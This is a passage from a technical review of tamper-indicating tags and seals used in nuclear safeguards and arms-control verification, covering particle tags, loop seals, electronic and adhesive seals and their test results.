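Merkle and colleagues tested a complete prototype the following year in 1,543 trials on three tags. An operator removed and repositioned the reader before every verification reading. The system completed 86 per cent of the trials and correctly validated the tag in all of those. In the other 14 per cent, the software failed before it could produce a result. Nearly three-quarters of those failures occurred because the software could not read the printed label, and most of the rest occurred during image capture. Misalignment never caused a failure. Merkle and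 colleagues thought that a barcode and more custom software would make the system more reliable.

About 1,330 completed trials without a false rejection is a good result for alignment, but that is far too few trials to show a one-in-a-million rate. By the same calculation as before, the rate could be as high as about one in 440. The trials also used only three tags, so they give little idea of how the system would perform on a badly made tag or one that had spent ten years outdoors.

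### Small cuts and careful copies

Neither test included a forgery, so the results, like BDM's error rates, show only that inspectors will not confuse two ordinary tags. A forged copy might score far above 0.46 per cent, and it would also meet the limits on shift, scale and rotation if the forger placed it carefully.

Small alterations are even harder for these methods to detect. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledged that their software could not tell whether someone had changed a small area of a tag. If a host cut out a twentieth of the pattern and filled the hole with new crystals, a typical score would fall from about 45 per cent to about 43 per cent. Scores for untouched tags had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so this drop would not look unusual to an inspector.

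The older correlation score is just as insensitive to partial changes. If someone replaces part of a tag with an unrelated pattern of equal brightness and the rest reads perfectly, the correlation roughly equals the untouched part's share of the light energy. A tag with a fifth of its pattern replaced would therefore score about 80, far above the pass mark of 20.6. This matters most when a tag lies across a seam and also serves as a seal, because the host may need to make only a small cut.

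Gonzales and colleagues planned to deal with this by aligning the two images, subtracting one from the other and looking for patches where the difference was too large to be random. They had not yet built that step in 2009, and a year later Merkle and colleagues were still developing software to tell accidental damage from tampering. Sandia National Laboratories' *Tamper Indicating Material* (2026) describes a different approach, a material that permanently changes colour, starting where someone has tampered with it and spreading outward.

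BDM had earlier written a program that let the inspector find very small changes by eye. It alternated the reference image and the new image more than once a second, so that anything different appeared to blink. Astronomers had long compared photographs of star fields this way. The inspector needed about two minutes to leave the main software, run the comparison and return, and BDM had not tested the program in the field. On the loop seals that BDM examined for tampering, an ordinary visual inspection found the evidence in about the same time.

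### Reading a tag without touching it

A host may not want foreign equipment to touch a missile or container, and a flat frame doesn't fit on a curved surface. In 2013 Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, in *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags*, proposed a reader that the inspector would hold above the tag. They expected the inspector's hand to tilt it by one or two degrees, enough to change the pattern in a framed reader's images, so they widened the beams to about 20 degrees on either side and enlarged the lens opening to keep each crystal glinting through small movements. To keep an uneven tag in focus, they planned to take one picture with each of 18 coloured lamps at each of seven focal depths, or 126 images in about 0.9 seconds.

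The version Sandia had built by 2014 was simpler, with three lamps, a four-megapixel camera and a cable to a desktop computer. The inspector holds it about ten centimetres from the tag and watches a screen showing two crosshairs and a circle that works like the bubble in a spirit level. The inspector brings the crosshairs together to correct sideways movement and rotation, and centres the circle to correct tilt and distance, which the software estimates from the sharpness of different parts of the image. Once the position is good enough, the camera takes about 100 frames in just over a second while the lamps flash in turn. The software keeps the four best frames for each lamp and compares their features with those in the reference images.

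Smartt and colleagues tried the reader on two existing tags. In 24 comparisons of a tag with its own reference images, between 7.9 and 35.6 per cent of the features matched, always above their arbitrary pass mark of 5 per cent. In five comparisons between the two tags, fewer than 0.04 per cent matched. The reader can clearly tell those two tags apart. But under one lamp, one of the tags never matched more than 13.3 per cent of the features in its own reference images, and two tags are too few to estimate the rate of false matches or false rejections. In July 2014, Smartt still listed the effect of human movement on alignment and image quality as something to test.

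Sandia continued to pursue the idea, and the US patent office granted a patent on the reader in February 2020. *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags* (Smartt, Sweatt and colleagues, 2020) describes the same alignment method and burst of images. It also suggests speeding up the reading with a colour camera that could record red, green and blue lamps at the same time.

The handheld reader measures a crystal's tilt to within about 6 degrees, compared with 1.7 degrees for the framed reader, and so loses some of the precision that makes a tag hard to copy. But each image shows about 12 times as many crystals, and the sharper camera records their positions and outlines in more detail. Smartt and colleagues combined these factors into a rough figure of merit, which was three times higher for the handheld reader. In their calculation, the extra crystals offset the less precise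 angles, and the advantage comes from position and shape. They cautioned that no formula can give an absolute value for security, because security depends on how hard it would be for an adversary to replicate a tag. A forger who can put thousands of crystals in the right places but can't control their tilt very well might have a better chance against the handheld reader, despite its higher figure of merit.

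## Loop seals: metal, fibre-optic and electronic

A particle tag can still match its reference pictures when the canister's lid is open, so inspectors secure the lid with a loop seal. They thread the loop through holes in the lid and canister and lock its ends. The lid then can't come off unless someone cuts the loop, pulls an end out of the seal body or breaks the metal around the holes.

A loop seal works even if the host can open the canister, as long as the host can't put everything back as it was.

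### The parts of a loop seal

The closure usually belongs to the host, so the inspector has to use whatever hasp or holes it already has. She also has to pull the loop tight, because slack might let someone lift the lid far enough to insert a tool.

The loop must show whether someone has cut and rejoined it. An inspector can judge a steel wire only by its surface, and a plastic sheath may hide a neat splice. With an optical fibre, she can also check the light passing through it, which a join usually changes.

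The seal body has to grip both ends of the wire. In Puck, an experimental Sandia seal described by Smartt and colleagues, the wire passes through small teeth that let it slide in only one direction, as in a cable tie. Behind the teeth is a hollow plastic cone that collapses if someone pulls hard on the wire. The part that holds the wire can be a seal's weak point even when nobody attacks it. When the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested seals for a fissile material store at Mayak in Russia, many wire loop seals failed the mechanical tests, mainly because of the type of grommet that held the wire.

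The body also needs a unique identifier. Without one, the host could cut off the whole seal, open the canister and fit a new seal of the same type.

These requirements can conflict, as they do in Puck. Its airtight body contains coloured beads that turn black if air gets in, but it also has to admit a wire, which pierces four rubbery plugs. Of 83 seals that Smartt and colleagues assembled for testing, one darkened on leaving the air-free glovebox and four more when the wire went in. All the designs with plugs darkened with age, and after three or four months at room temperature some looked as if someone had tampered with them. Only seals with solid lids and no plugs, which cannot hold a wire, still looked fresh after four months.

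### The metal cap seal

Since 1966 the IAEA has used a copper and brass seal adapted from a US Internal Revenue Service seal. The inspector secures the ends of the wire inside the base and snaps a double copper cap onto the base. Before the seal goes into the field, staff add a number and scratch the inner surfaces at random. The scratches serve as the identifier because they are easy to make but hard to reproduce, and the host can't readily study them while the cap is closed.

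On a later visit, the inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the scratches with their reference images. The seal is small and light and survives extreme conditions, but each one works only once, and checking it takes a lot of labour. The inspector also can't learn of a mismatch until after leaving the site.

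The wire has no identifier of its own. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) mentions research on an instrument that would use eddy currents, small electric currents induced in metal, to find cuts and splices in the standard IAEA wire. It also mentions that a laser could identify the seal in place from the texture of its outer surface. Either method would let the inspector check more on site without changing the seal.

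Age is another problem. Smartt and colleagues note that the longer a seal stays in place, the more time an adversary has to plan an attack on it, so good practice is to replace seals periodically. Replacing a seal with another of the same design doesn't help if somebody has found a weakness in that design, and the IAEA had used this one for decades.

### COBRA and its cut fibres

COBRA's loop is a bundle of optical fibres. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts some of the strands, and she can't choose which ones. Light sent into one end of the loop then comes out of the other as a pattern of bright and dark points, which she photographs as the reference reading.

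The same pattern identifies the seal and helps to protect the loop. A host who cuts the bundle partway along and wants to rejoin it must match every bright strand to its own other half, losing so little light that each point in the pattern looks as bright as before. Joining the strands in the wrong order would rearrange the pattern.

An inspector can verify the seal on site without removing it. Vodrazka and Cermak's *Cobra Sealing System* (1991) describes almost sixty seals that the IAEA installed at two Canadian facilities after its field trials. Inspectors could check them in extreme weather without replacing them, which saved time and disturbed the operators less. The installers had to choose conduits and housings to protect the seals.

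COBRA costs more than a metal seal and takes longer to install. It withstands most conditions well but is sensitive to radiation, which is a drawback for a nuclear seal. Three COBRA seals also failed PNNL's mechanical tests. By 2013 developers were looking at adding reflective particles to the seal body, which would give inspectors a pattern to check that doesn't depend on the fibres.

### Electronic seals

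A passive seal can show that someone has opened a container since the last visit, and an electronic seal can also record when and for how long. *Material Sealing and Monitoring* (Hymel, 2014) outlines a typical electronic design: a circuit that monitors the loop, a processor, a memory for events, sensors that detect tampering with the case, and a unit that authenticates the data. Electronic seals cost more than passive ones and may need maintenance, but inspectors can learn of an opening sooner and spend less time near radioactive material.

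The German research centre at Jülich developed VACOSS, the Variable Coding Seal System. Its case sends a pulse of light into one end of a fibre every 125 or 250 milliseconds and checks that the pulse arrives at the other end. If it doesn't, the seal records an event. The seal's two lithium batteries last 18 months.

The inspector doesn't have to cut anything, so VACOSS suits containers that the operator opens regularly. She reads the log and compares it with the openings the operator has declared. But the memory holds only ten loop events, so a busy operator could fill it quickly. In 1998 the IAEA asked for future seals that could store 1,000 events, work with loops up to 100 metres long and run for more than two years on a battery.

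BDM tested a version called VACOSS-S for the Defense Nuclear Agency, and Hill and colleagues report that it generally met the manufacturer's specifications. But the connectors on one seal corroded after rain and salt-fog tests, and the seal then had trouble recording loop events. One of the two battery models also failed early. The manufacturer was working on both faults.

Around 2006 the IAEA saw the Electro-Optical Sealing System (EOSS) as the replacement for VACOSS. It also uses a fibre loop, but its batteries last three years and its memory keeps the log even without power. A host that could edit the log could remove the record of an opening, so EOSS authenticates its data with a cipher called triple DES. With such a cipher, the seal and the checker share a secret key, so anyone able to check a record could also forge one.

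The IAEA authorised a successor to EOSS, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS), in 2022. "Asymmetric" presumably refers to public-key cryptography, in which the seal signs its records with a secret key and others check them with a public key that can't produce signatures. The agency had preferred this arrangement since its 1998 requirements. Public-key signing would matter most where two inspectorates, or an inspectorate and a host, want to read the same seal without trusting each other with a secret key.

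By mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed AUAS in eight facilities in four states and had finished designing a wireless version, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Sandia had already built a wireless fibre-loop seal for the agency, the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, which sends encrypted reports by radio to a central receiver. When an electronic seal detects an opening, it can also trigger a camera to photograph whoever is there.

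The IAEA reported that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 per cent of the time in the year to June 2025. The agency calculates that figure from system failures, so it is evidence that the equipment is reliable, but it has little bearing on how well a seal would resist a determined host.

### The new passive seal and the pace of replacement

The IAEA spent years looking for a better seal than the metal cap. Enders, Baird and colleagues explain in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (2021) that the agency had to balance cost, security and ease of use, and that the old seal had become part of the culture of safeguards. The new seal also had to be acceptable for joint use with others.

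The agency chose the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, a loop seal of aluminium and polycarbonate that needs no tools to apply. Its parts are etched with distinctive patterns. An inspector checks these with a handheld reader that stores reference images of the seal and a record of where it is, who attached it and when. The inspector gets the result on the spot, without having to send the seal to Vienna.

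According to *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2022, the seal took 12 months to develop, during which staff assessed thousands of variations. The chapter states that nobody can replicate the etched patterns without detection, but this is the agency's judgement of its own seal, and the chapter gives no error rates or results of attempted forgeries to support it.

To see how large a job the replacement is, it helps to know how many seals the IAEA uses. Sandia's slides put the total for about 2006 at some 30,000 passive seals, 2,000 active seals and 300 to 500 seals for special applications. They also give yearly figures for individual types, with no date but with a sum close to those totals:

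| Seal | Approximate number used per year |
|---|---|
| Metal cap | 18,000 |
| Adhesive | 12,000 |
| VACOSS | 1,500 |
| COBRA | 1,200 |

More recent figures are slightly different because they count seals checked, and inspectors can check the same COBRA or electronic seal many times. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, and its 2022 report gives the usual number as nearly 30,000 a year. Inspectors spent 14,066 days in the field in 2022, or about one day for every two seals, so even a small time saving on each seal adds up.

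The IAEA began the replacement in 2022 with what it called "several" new seals and planned to use more from 2023. In August 2025 it reported that the new seal "continues to gradually replace" the old one, without giving a number. The new seal is clearly past the trial stage, but both types were still in service three years after the change began. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification*, published in January 2026, lists new containment technologies "with improved security and efficiency" among the things for which the agency wants outside support, but not among its 17 highest priorities.

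### Loops for missiles

American laboratories designed loop seals for START at about the same time as the reflective particle tag. These seals were meant to identify a missile as well as show whether something had been opened, so their designers put more effort into the identifier.

STAR, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had a loop of 18 glass fibres. Nine were for detecting tampering. The other nine ran through a coupler that let light leak from each fibre into its neighbours, an effect called crosstalk. The amount of light that leaked between any two fibres depended on how they happened to lie in the coupler, which gave each seal its signature.

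To read the seal, the inspector connected a device that sent laser light into each of the nine fibres in turn and measured how much came out of the other eight. The device did this at two wavelengths and two polarisations (directions in which the light wave vibrates), giving 9 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 288 crosstalk measurements per seal. The prototype's connectors and scanning device caused so many problems that BDM could not take enough readings to find out whether the signatures were unique, or even whether the same seal gave the same signature twice. STAR's fine signature also made the seal harder to read, because the device had to line up one very thin fibre with nine others every time.

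Python was Sandia's simpler alternative. It had 64 plastic fibres in a clear sheath, with their ends in a clear, marbled polycarbonate block. A blade pushed through a slot damaged some of the fibres at random, as in COBRA, and the base of the block carried a patch of reflective particles. If each fibre were either lit or dark, at most 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) patterns would be possible. The real number would be much smaller if the blade tends to damage neighbouring fibres together, though partly dimmed fibres would add some patterns.

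BDM expected Python to outperform STAR in eight of the ten categories where it found a difference. But Python was then only a design that Sandia had described to BDM verbally, while STAR was a prototype with known faults. The comparison therefore supports the idea of a simpler seal more than it supports Python itself.

The Defense Nuclear Agency then asked BDM to develop its own inexpensive design. BDM produced the Secure Loop Inspectable Tag/Seal (SLITS), whose loop an inspector checks by sight and touch. The ends of the loop sit in a clear block filled with epoxy and reflective particles, and the reader matches the image of the particles, as in a particle tag. The loop can pass through a hasp or wrap tightly around the item.

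BDM made two kinds of loop for SLITS. One had a Kevlar core inside a Teflon tube, with a braid of Kynar, another plastic, around the tube. The other had a Kevlar strand and a plastic optical fibre inside a transparent Teflon tube. BDM chose these materials because they are very hard to bond without leaving a visible seam. The optical fibre could help an inspector find a splice, but after field tests BDM preferred the braided loop, in which a forger would have to repair both the braid and the tube.

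SLITS works only if the inspector can see and feel the whole loop, or can take it off and replace it at each visit. BDM designed the Passive Tamper Indicating Loop Seal (PTILS) for loops that run partly behind a missile or through a space too dangerous to reach. The inspector needs access only to the joint block, which carries a particle pattern. The loop contains a reinforced plastic optical fibre, which she checks by timing reflections of light.

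### Finding a splice from the return time of light

The instrument for this is an optical time-domain reflectometer, which telephone engineers also use to find faults in buried cables. It sends a very short pulse of light into one end of a fibre and records how much light comes back, and when. An intact fibre scatters a little light back from every point, so the recording is a smooth line that slopes gently down. A splice can appear as a sharp peak, because some light reflects from the join, or as a sudden drop, because less light gets past it.

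The return time gives the distance. Light travels through the fibre at c/n, where c is its speed in a vacuum and n is the fibre's refractive index. In time t it goes to the splice and back, a distance of 2d, so

d = ct / 2n

Take an acrylic fibre, with a refractive index of about 1.49, and suppose that a new peak appears 30 nanoseconds after the pulse enters the fibre. The splice is then at

d = (3.00 × 10⁸ m/s × 30 × 10⁻⁹ s) / (2 × 1.49) = 3.02 m

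The inspector can go straight to that part of the loop, or report the splice even if she can't get to it.

The length of the pulse limits how much detail is visible. A one-nanosecond pulse blurs together features less than about 10 centimetres apart. The strong reflection where light enters the fibre can also hide a splice just beyond it, so the part of the loop nearest the block is worth checking carefully by eye.

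In PTILS, the computer compares the new recording with one made when the inspector installed the seal, because even an untampered loop may have bends or flaws that produce small peaks. The comparison can also reveal a change in length. If the host replaces part of the fibre and makes the loop 10 centimetres longer, the reflection from the far end arrives about one nanosecond later.

Hill and colleagues describe a "red light/green light" result, which means the inspector doesn't have to make a judgement. Someone still has to set the difference that turns the light red, and a very good splice might fall below that limit. BDM completed a prototype and tested its functions, but did only limited environmental testing, so there was less evidence on how much heat, cold and vibration would change the recording of an untouched loop. The Defense Nuclear Agency archived both of BDM's seals when the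 contract ended.

### Sealing bolts and entangled light

Some containers need a seal that also holds the lid down. An ultrasonic sealing bolt does this for containers of spent nuclear fuel under water, where threading a wire would be difficult. The inspector places a transducer on the bolt to send pulses of ultrasound into it and pick up the echoes. The echoes form a pattern unique to that bolt, which the inspector compares with the pattern recorded at installation.

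In 1990, BDM proposed using a rigid ultrasonic seal and a fibre-optic loop seal together on the pits in which factories cast solid rocket motors. The seals would hold the pit's lid to the casting vessel, and a video camera would record both. To open the pit undetected, the host would have had to defeat two unrelated devices without being caught on video.

Littmann, Sironi and colleagues (2015) added an optical fibre to an ultrasonic bolt that the IAEA had already approved. The resulting Ultrasonic Optical Sealing Bolt is designed for dry storage casks, which may hold spent fuel for decades. Inspectors can connect the fibre to another seal. The first installation, at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania in June 2014, used both EOSS and COBRA. If either the ultrasonic or the optical method fails, the other may still show that the cask has stayed closed, so inspectors would not have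 to measure its contents again.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has worked on a different weakness, in seals that send light round a loop and raise an alarm if it stops arriving. An intruder who can imitate the light source could feed the detector a copy and then open the loop. Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging* describes a seal designed by Travis Humble, a scientist at the laboratory, that sends out pairs of entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked more closely than those of ordinary light can be. The seal checks that the link is still there when the photons arrive. Quantum physics prevents an intruder from copying the photons' unknown state, so substitute light would fail the check.

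Humble was still working towards a prototype, and the main difficulty was that nobody sold a suitable light source ready-made. Even a perfect version would protect only the path of the light. The host might attack the detector or the electronics that report the result, so those would need a tamper-indicating case, as any other electronic seal does.

### What the object has to provide

Each of these designs asks something of the object, and a container's owner may not have planned for it.

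| Seal | Attachment point | What the inspector has to reach | Power in the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Opening for a wire | Wire and body, to remove the seal | None |
| Field Verifiable Passive Seal | Opening for a wire | Body, with a handheld reader | None |
| COBRA | Opening for a fibre bundle | Body, with a camera | None |
| VACOSS, EOSS | Opening for a fibre | Data connection | Battery |
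| SLITS | Opening, or a shape the loop can't slip off | The whole loop and the block | None |
| PTILS | Opening for a fibre | Joint block only | None |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Bolt hole | Bolt, with a transducer | None |

A loop seal protects only what it closes, so the opening that the loop passes through has to be in the right place. A chip package has no hasp and normally no hole made for a loop.

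Puck's body is about 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres high. It uses the same type of wire as the metal cap seal, which is 1.24 millimetres thick including its plastic coating. The seal is small on a fuel cask, but on a circuit board it would be six times as wide as a typical security chip, and the wire would need a clear route around or through the parts it was sealing.

Access for reading a seal can matter more than the seal's size. An inspector can read PTILS when most of the loop is hidden, but SLITS would be a poor choice there. Electronic seals can report by cable or radio, which avoids a visit but requires the host to accept a device that transmits from its building.

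Electronic seals need a battery that lasts until someone can change it. EOSS has its batteries and connectors in an outer compartment, separate from the parts that protect the log, so technicians can service the seal without opening its most sensitive section.

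## Adhesive seals, tamper-indicating materials and other identifiers

An adhesive seal needs only a clean surface, so it can go where a loop seal can't, including across the edge of a chip package. The inspector presses a label over the joint between two parts. Anyone who opens the joint then has to tear or peel the label, and the label should show it.

### Where a label comes apart

Commercial tamper tape is one or more layers of plastic with an adhesive backing. When pulled, it fails at its weakest point. The film may tear, the layers may separate, or the adhesive may detach from the surface. Tearing and separation leave damage that is hard to hide. If the adhesive detaches first, the tape comes off whole, and the host can open the container and stick the tape back on.

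As with a particle tag, the grip on the surface has to be stronger than the bonds inside the label. Suppose, for illustration, that peeling the adhesive off clean steel takes 20 newtons and separating the label's layers takes 8. Pulling on the label would then separate the layers before the adhesive came off the steel. On a waxy plastic, the adhesive might hold with only 5 newtons, and the label would lift off intact. A solvent, heat or cold could weaken the grip on steel in the same way. For labels containing electronics, Hill and colleagues wanted an adhesive that would bond well in the cold and fall apart in solvent.

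A label that looks intact is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it, since a host who had removed it cleanly would make sure it looked that way. VAT's *choosing seals and using PSA seals 2006* (2006), advice from a team that assesses the vulnerability of seals, recommends watching closely how the label behaves as the inspector removes it. The team considers this the best test for tampering, but it uses up the seal. The inspector should also compare the label with an unused one and switch back and forth between before-and-after photographs, as BDM's blink program did with particle tags. VAT thought that without such photographs these labels were useful in only a few situations, such as bluffing about the ability to detect tampering.

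The IAEA tried to find weaknesses earlier. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards* (Brockman, Johnston and colleagues, 2010) describes how vulnerability assessors joined the design team for an improved label, the VOID-3 seal. This raised the cost and delayed deployment, but let the team deal with faults before the design was final.

### A tape with reflective particles

Pacific Northwest Laboratory (now PNNL) worked with 3M to put a disc of hematite particles inside a commercial tamper tape. The disc gave each label its own pattern, and a label is easier to apply than wet resin.

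BDM first tested labels without the disc. They stuck well to stainless steel and graphite-epoxy, but needed more than 48 hours to grip painted aluminium. On fibreglass-epoxy they still came off easily after 72 hours. They did not stick to plates chilled to about −29°C. On plates heated to 46°C they stuck very quickly, and the adhesive and window tended to stay behind when testers tried to remove the labels. If an inspector sealed a painted container and left the same day, the host might therefore still be able to peel the label off.

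BDM then tested six labels with discs. Three of the labels had visibly more particles than the others. To pass, a label had to score at least 63 out of 100 against its own reference reading, about the lowest score that ordinary particle tags typically achieved. All six passed at room temperature and at 50°C. At −10°C the three sparse labels failed, and they failed again after warming up, while the three dense ones passed throughout. No label scored high enough to pass as another.

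Applying the labels to a surface stretched the discs. The sparse ones failed again, while the dense ones passed with lower scores. Scores improved when BDM took the reference reading after application, which suggests that inspectors might have to record each label on site rather than before sending it out. The pass mark was much stricter than the 20.6 BDM used for the treaty tag, so some of the failed labels might have passed at 20.6.

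Extreme cold also made the disc brittle enough to peel off with little effort. The host could deliberately chill a label to remove it, which is a worse security problem than a low score. BDM had already rejected particles in tape for START. It doubted that the pattern would stay stable in flexible layers, or that inspectors would detect tampering by an adversary with unlimited resources.

### Materials that record damage

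A host can avoid disturbing a label by drilling through the side of the box. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes materials that show damage wherever it occurs. Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory built a seal with a ceramic body that breaks into fragments that are hard to reassemble. Its transparent coating fluoresces under ultraviolet light, and conductive layers in its cap detect penetration electrically. A glass seal under development with the IAEA relied on the same brittleness. The survey explains the principle of both seals but gives no results from attempts to defeat them.

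Metal surfaces can also show tampering. Anodising gives aluminium an oxide skin with a different texture from the metal beneath, so a cut is visible. Inspectors can also detect drilling, plugging or re-welding by using an eddy-current instrument to compare the metal's electrical and magnetic properties with an earlier scan. Eddy-current scanning suits conductive containers that the host owns and won't let anyone coat. With any surface that shows damage, inspectors must allow for scratches from ordinary industrial use.

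Sandia has recently tried to make damage obvious without instruments. In *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response (Final Project Report)* (2021), Smartt, Benin and colleagues compare their "bleeding" materials to bruised skin that never heals. They suggest using the materials for whole cabinets and seal bodies, or spraying or painting them onto walls and circuit boards.

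The best-tested version is the filling of Puck, the experimental loop seal. Its coloured beads are made of the absorbent material used in nappies, soaked in an alkaline solution of L-DOPA. Oxygen turns L-DOPA into a dark substance like melanin, the pigment in skin. The random arrangement of the beads also serves as a unique identifier.

Smartt and colleagues dropped Pucks from heights of up to three metres and pressed them with a force of 350 pounds (about 1,560 newtons) without visible damage. The seals looked unchanged after up to four days at −30, 30 or 40°C, but darkened at 55 and 70°C. The darkened seals still turned fully black within two hours of being drilled with a 1.6-millimetre hole. The IAEA had asked for seals that could withstand −50 to 150°C for up to three years, so the tests covered only a small part of that requirement. Ultraviolet light also darkened the seals. After 12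 days against a neutron source, some were so black that drilling made no visible difference.

In an ageing trial of Puck seals, Smartt and colleagues counted about 20 that had falsely blackened after 128 days. That was roughly a quarter of the total, which their slides give as 70 and their paper as 85. The trial exposed a weakness in the seals' plugs, which probably dry out and let air in. A sealed enclosure or a coating would not need plugs, so the material may suit those uses better than a loop seal. On a chip package, though, it would have to withstand years of heat, and processors can easily run at temperatures that darkened Puck within days.

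By early 2024 the team had applied for patents and made entire enclosures from the material, according to Sandia Lab News (2024). The team was still considering whether to seek funding for field tests and look for companies to sell the technology. The enclosures won an R&D 100 award, a prize for new technology, in 2025 (Rock-Torcivia, *R&D 100 Winners protecting nuclear materials*). The prize recognises a working invention but does not replace a field trial or a serious attempt to defeat the material. Sandia and Oak Ridge are also developing a larger Puck with a surface acoustic wave chip, which would identify the seal from a distance and monitor the wire without a battery.

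### Sound, microwaves and print

Some of the identifiers that BDM assessed for treaties used the item itself as the tag, so nothing had to be glued on. Pacific Northwest Laboratory's ultrasonic system sent pulses into a missile's composite casing. Fibres, resin and small flaws reflected the sound differently, and the echoes from a patch five centimetres square served as the reference reading. A scan took 30 seconds, and the whole procedure took about ten minutes.

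Hill and colleagues report that different samples gave different patterns, so false acceptance was unlikely, but false rejection was a problem. Results varied with the operator and the exact position of the scanner, especially on fibreglass, and in some trials a genuine sample scored no better than a different one. The cartridge that carried sound into the casing worked only above freezing, and the ultrasound could not get through the cork or other protective covering on most composite parts of American missiles. Nobody knew whether the echoes would stay stable over years, and finding out would have required long tests of every material. In October 1991 a member of the laboratory's staff recommended putting the hardware on hold, and the Defense Nuclear Agency stopped the work.

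Los Alamos National Laboratory used sound to examine the whole object. One transducer made the object vibrate at a range of frequencies while another recorded which frequencies produced the strongest response. Small differences in shape and material shift these resonances. In July 1992, BDM and Los Alamos collected more than 1,000 sets of readings from 16 Minuteman missiles and missile stages. Readings agreed well as long as nobody moved the sensors. After an operator had removed and replaced them, BDM could not confidently identify a particular missile, or even its type. The method was better at detecting what was inside chemical munitions, where the task was to identify the type of object rather than the individual one.

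A third system, also from Pacific Northwest, identified printed labels by microscopic irregularities in the ink. The inspector took a magnified video image of a bar code and laid it over the reference image on a screen. BDM saw only a demonstration and a set of supplied images. In labels from one print run, the blank areas and the edges of the bars looked very similar, and only the texture inside the bars differed clearly. BDM thought many of the differences were too subtle for an inspector to judge by eye and recommended a numerical score. It thought the system could be useful where inspectors had to track many items and needed only moderate protection.

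The Idaho National Engineering Laboratory's tag was a small circuit of diodes that inspectors could read without touching it. A transmitter swept through microwave frequencies from 2.7 to 4.0 gigahertz. The diodes distorted the signal and sent some of it back at three times the frequency, between 8.1 and 12 gigahertz. Small differences between diodes, and the way the diodes affected each other, gave each tag its signature.

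The prototype's circuit sat on a rigid ceramic board, which a host could remove and attach to another missile without leaving evidence. BDM tried gluing the components directly to the surface so that removal would change the circuit, but this weakened the response. Temperature changed the signature with either mounting, and none of the comparison methods BDM tried could compensate.

### The Cornerstone chip

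Lawrence Livermore's Cornerstone tag used cryptography instead of a random pattern. A microprocessor held the tag's identity and encrypted its data with triple DES, the cipher used in the EOSS seal. A second circuit measured the capacitance (ability to store electric charge) between the tag and a conductor bonded to the item. Moving the tag by even less than ten micrometres would change the reading. The version BDM reviewed had no battery, so it couldn't record when someone moved it.

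An encrypted reply is good evidence that the right chip is answering, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Hill and colleagues point out that breaking the packaging would damage a particle pattern but need not damage the data on a chip. A host might move the silicon to another item, or read out its contents and copy them to another chip. The movement sensor was meant to prevent the move, and the encryption and a protective coating were meant to prevent the copying. BDM could not test a complete system and did not have the results of an adversarial review by Los Alamos.

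START's ground rules excluded active tags, and intelligence agencies feared that electronic tags might secretly gather data. BDM therefore left chips out of its design work for the treaty, though it thought they could be useful for tracking dismantled weapons. One BDM sketch showed a chip between layers of tamper tape, with fragile wires above and below, so that lifting the tape would cut the power or alter the data.

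### A token that stays near the item

Unlike these methods, Sandia's Buddy Tag, from the early 1990s, requires neither access to the item nor anything attached to it. The host receives one tag for each permitted item and keeps it on the same site as the item. Any tag can stand for any item, so the tags don't reveal which warhead has moved where.

Suppose a host has tags for 50 warheads and keeps 25 tags at each of two sites, but site A holds 30 warheads. When inspectors announce a visit to site A, the host is five tags short. It could bring five from site B, but motion sensors in the tags would record the journey. It could try to take five warheads out, so the inspecting side must also monitor the site's perimeter from the moment it announces the visit. On arrival, inspectors check and count the tags, then count the warheads by eye without touching them.

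*Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that Princeton University and Sandia built to revive the idea. Glaser's 2021 slides, which have the same main title, put the project's budget at $150,000. The prototype contains a Raspberry Pi (a small, inexpensive computer) and a motion sensor with accelerometers, gyroscopes and inclinometers. A yellow light means the tag hasn't moved but hasn't yet been on for the required time, perhaps 24 or 48 hours. Green means it has stayed still for long enough, and red means it has moved. The batteries last a little over a day.

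The tag had to report any move of more than one metre and ignore moves of less than 0.75 metres. The team admitted that these limits were arbitrary, and they are very hard to meet by adding up acceleration. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces an error in position of

x = ½at²

The sensor's smallest step is about two millionths of the acceleration due to gravity, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ metres per second squared. An uncorrected error of that size would put the calculated position off by one metre after about five minutes and by more than 70 kilometres after a day. The Princeton team also tried a statistical method that looks for changes in the pattern of vibration. Early tests used industrial background noise, but the method still needed tests with slower vibrations and very gentle movements. One reviewer suggested satellite positioning, which is accurate to a few metres and doesn't accumulate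 errors. That accuracy would be enough to tell one site from another, although a tag in a bunker might get no signal.

The Buddy Tag also depends on older tags and seals. The designers planned to identify each Buddy Tag with a reflective particle tag, and made holes in its aluminium case for a seal such as COBRA. If the host could copy the particle tag or open the case undetected, the motion record would be worthless. The sensor and the case each cost several thousand dollars, and the project ended before anyone ran a full inspection exercise or a vulnerability analysis.

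Mock-ups could also pass the count, as the 2016 account of the scheme acknowledged. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or measuring a random sample of warheads, which would bring back some of the intrusion the tag was meant to avoid. They also note that small items make the perimeter harder to monitor. This would be a greater problem for chip packages, which fit in a pocket, than for warheads.

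| Identifier | What the inspector measures | What binds it to the item | Reader contact | Weakness found in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape with particle disc | Glints from crystals | Adhesive | Reader head over the label | Poor grip on some surfaces; sparse discs failed in cold |
| Puck | Colour and bead pattern | Wire loop | None | Darkened with age and heat |
| Ultrasonic scan | Echoes inside a composite | Part of the item | Yes | Rejected genuine samples after small changes in position |
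| Acoustic resonance | Frequencies at which the item vibrates | Part of the item | Usually | Readings changed when sensors were replaced |
| Micro-video | Texture of printed ink | Label adhesive | Yes | Differences too subtle to judge by eye |
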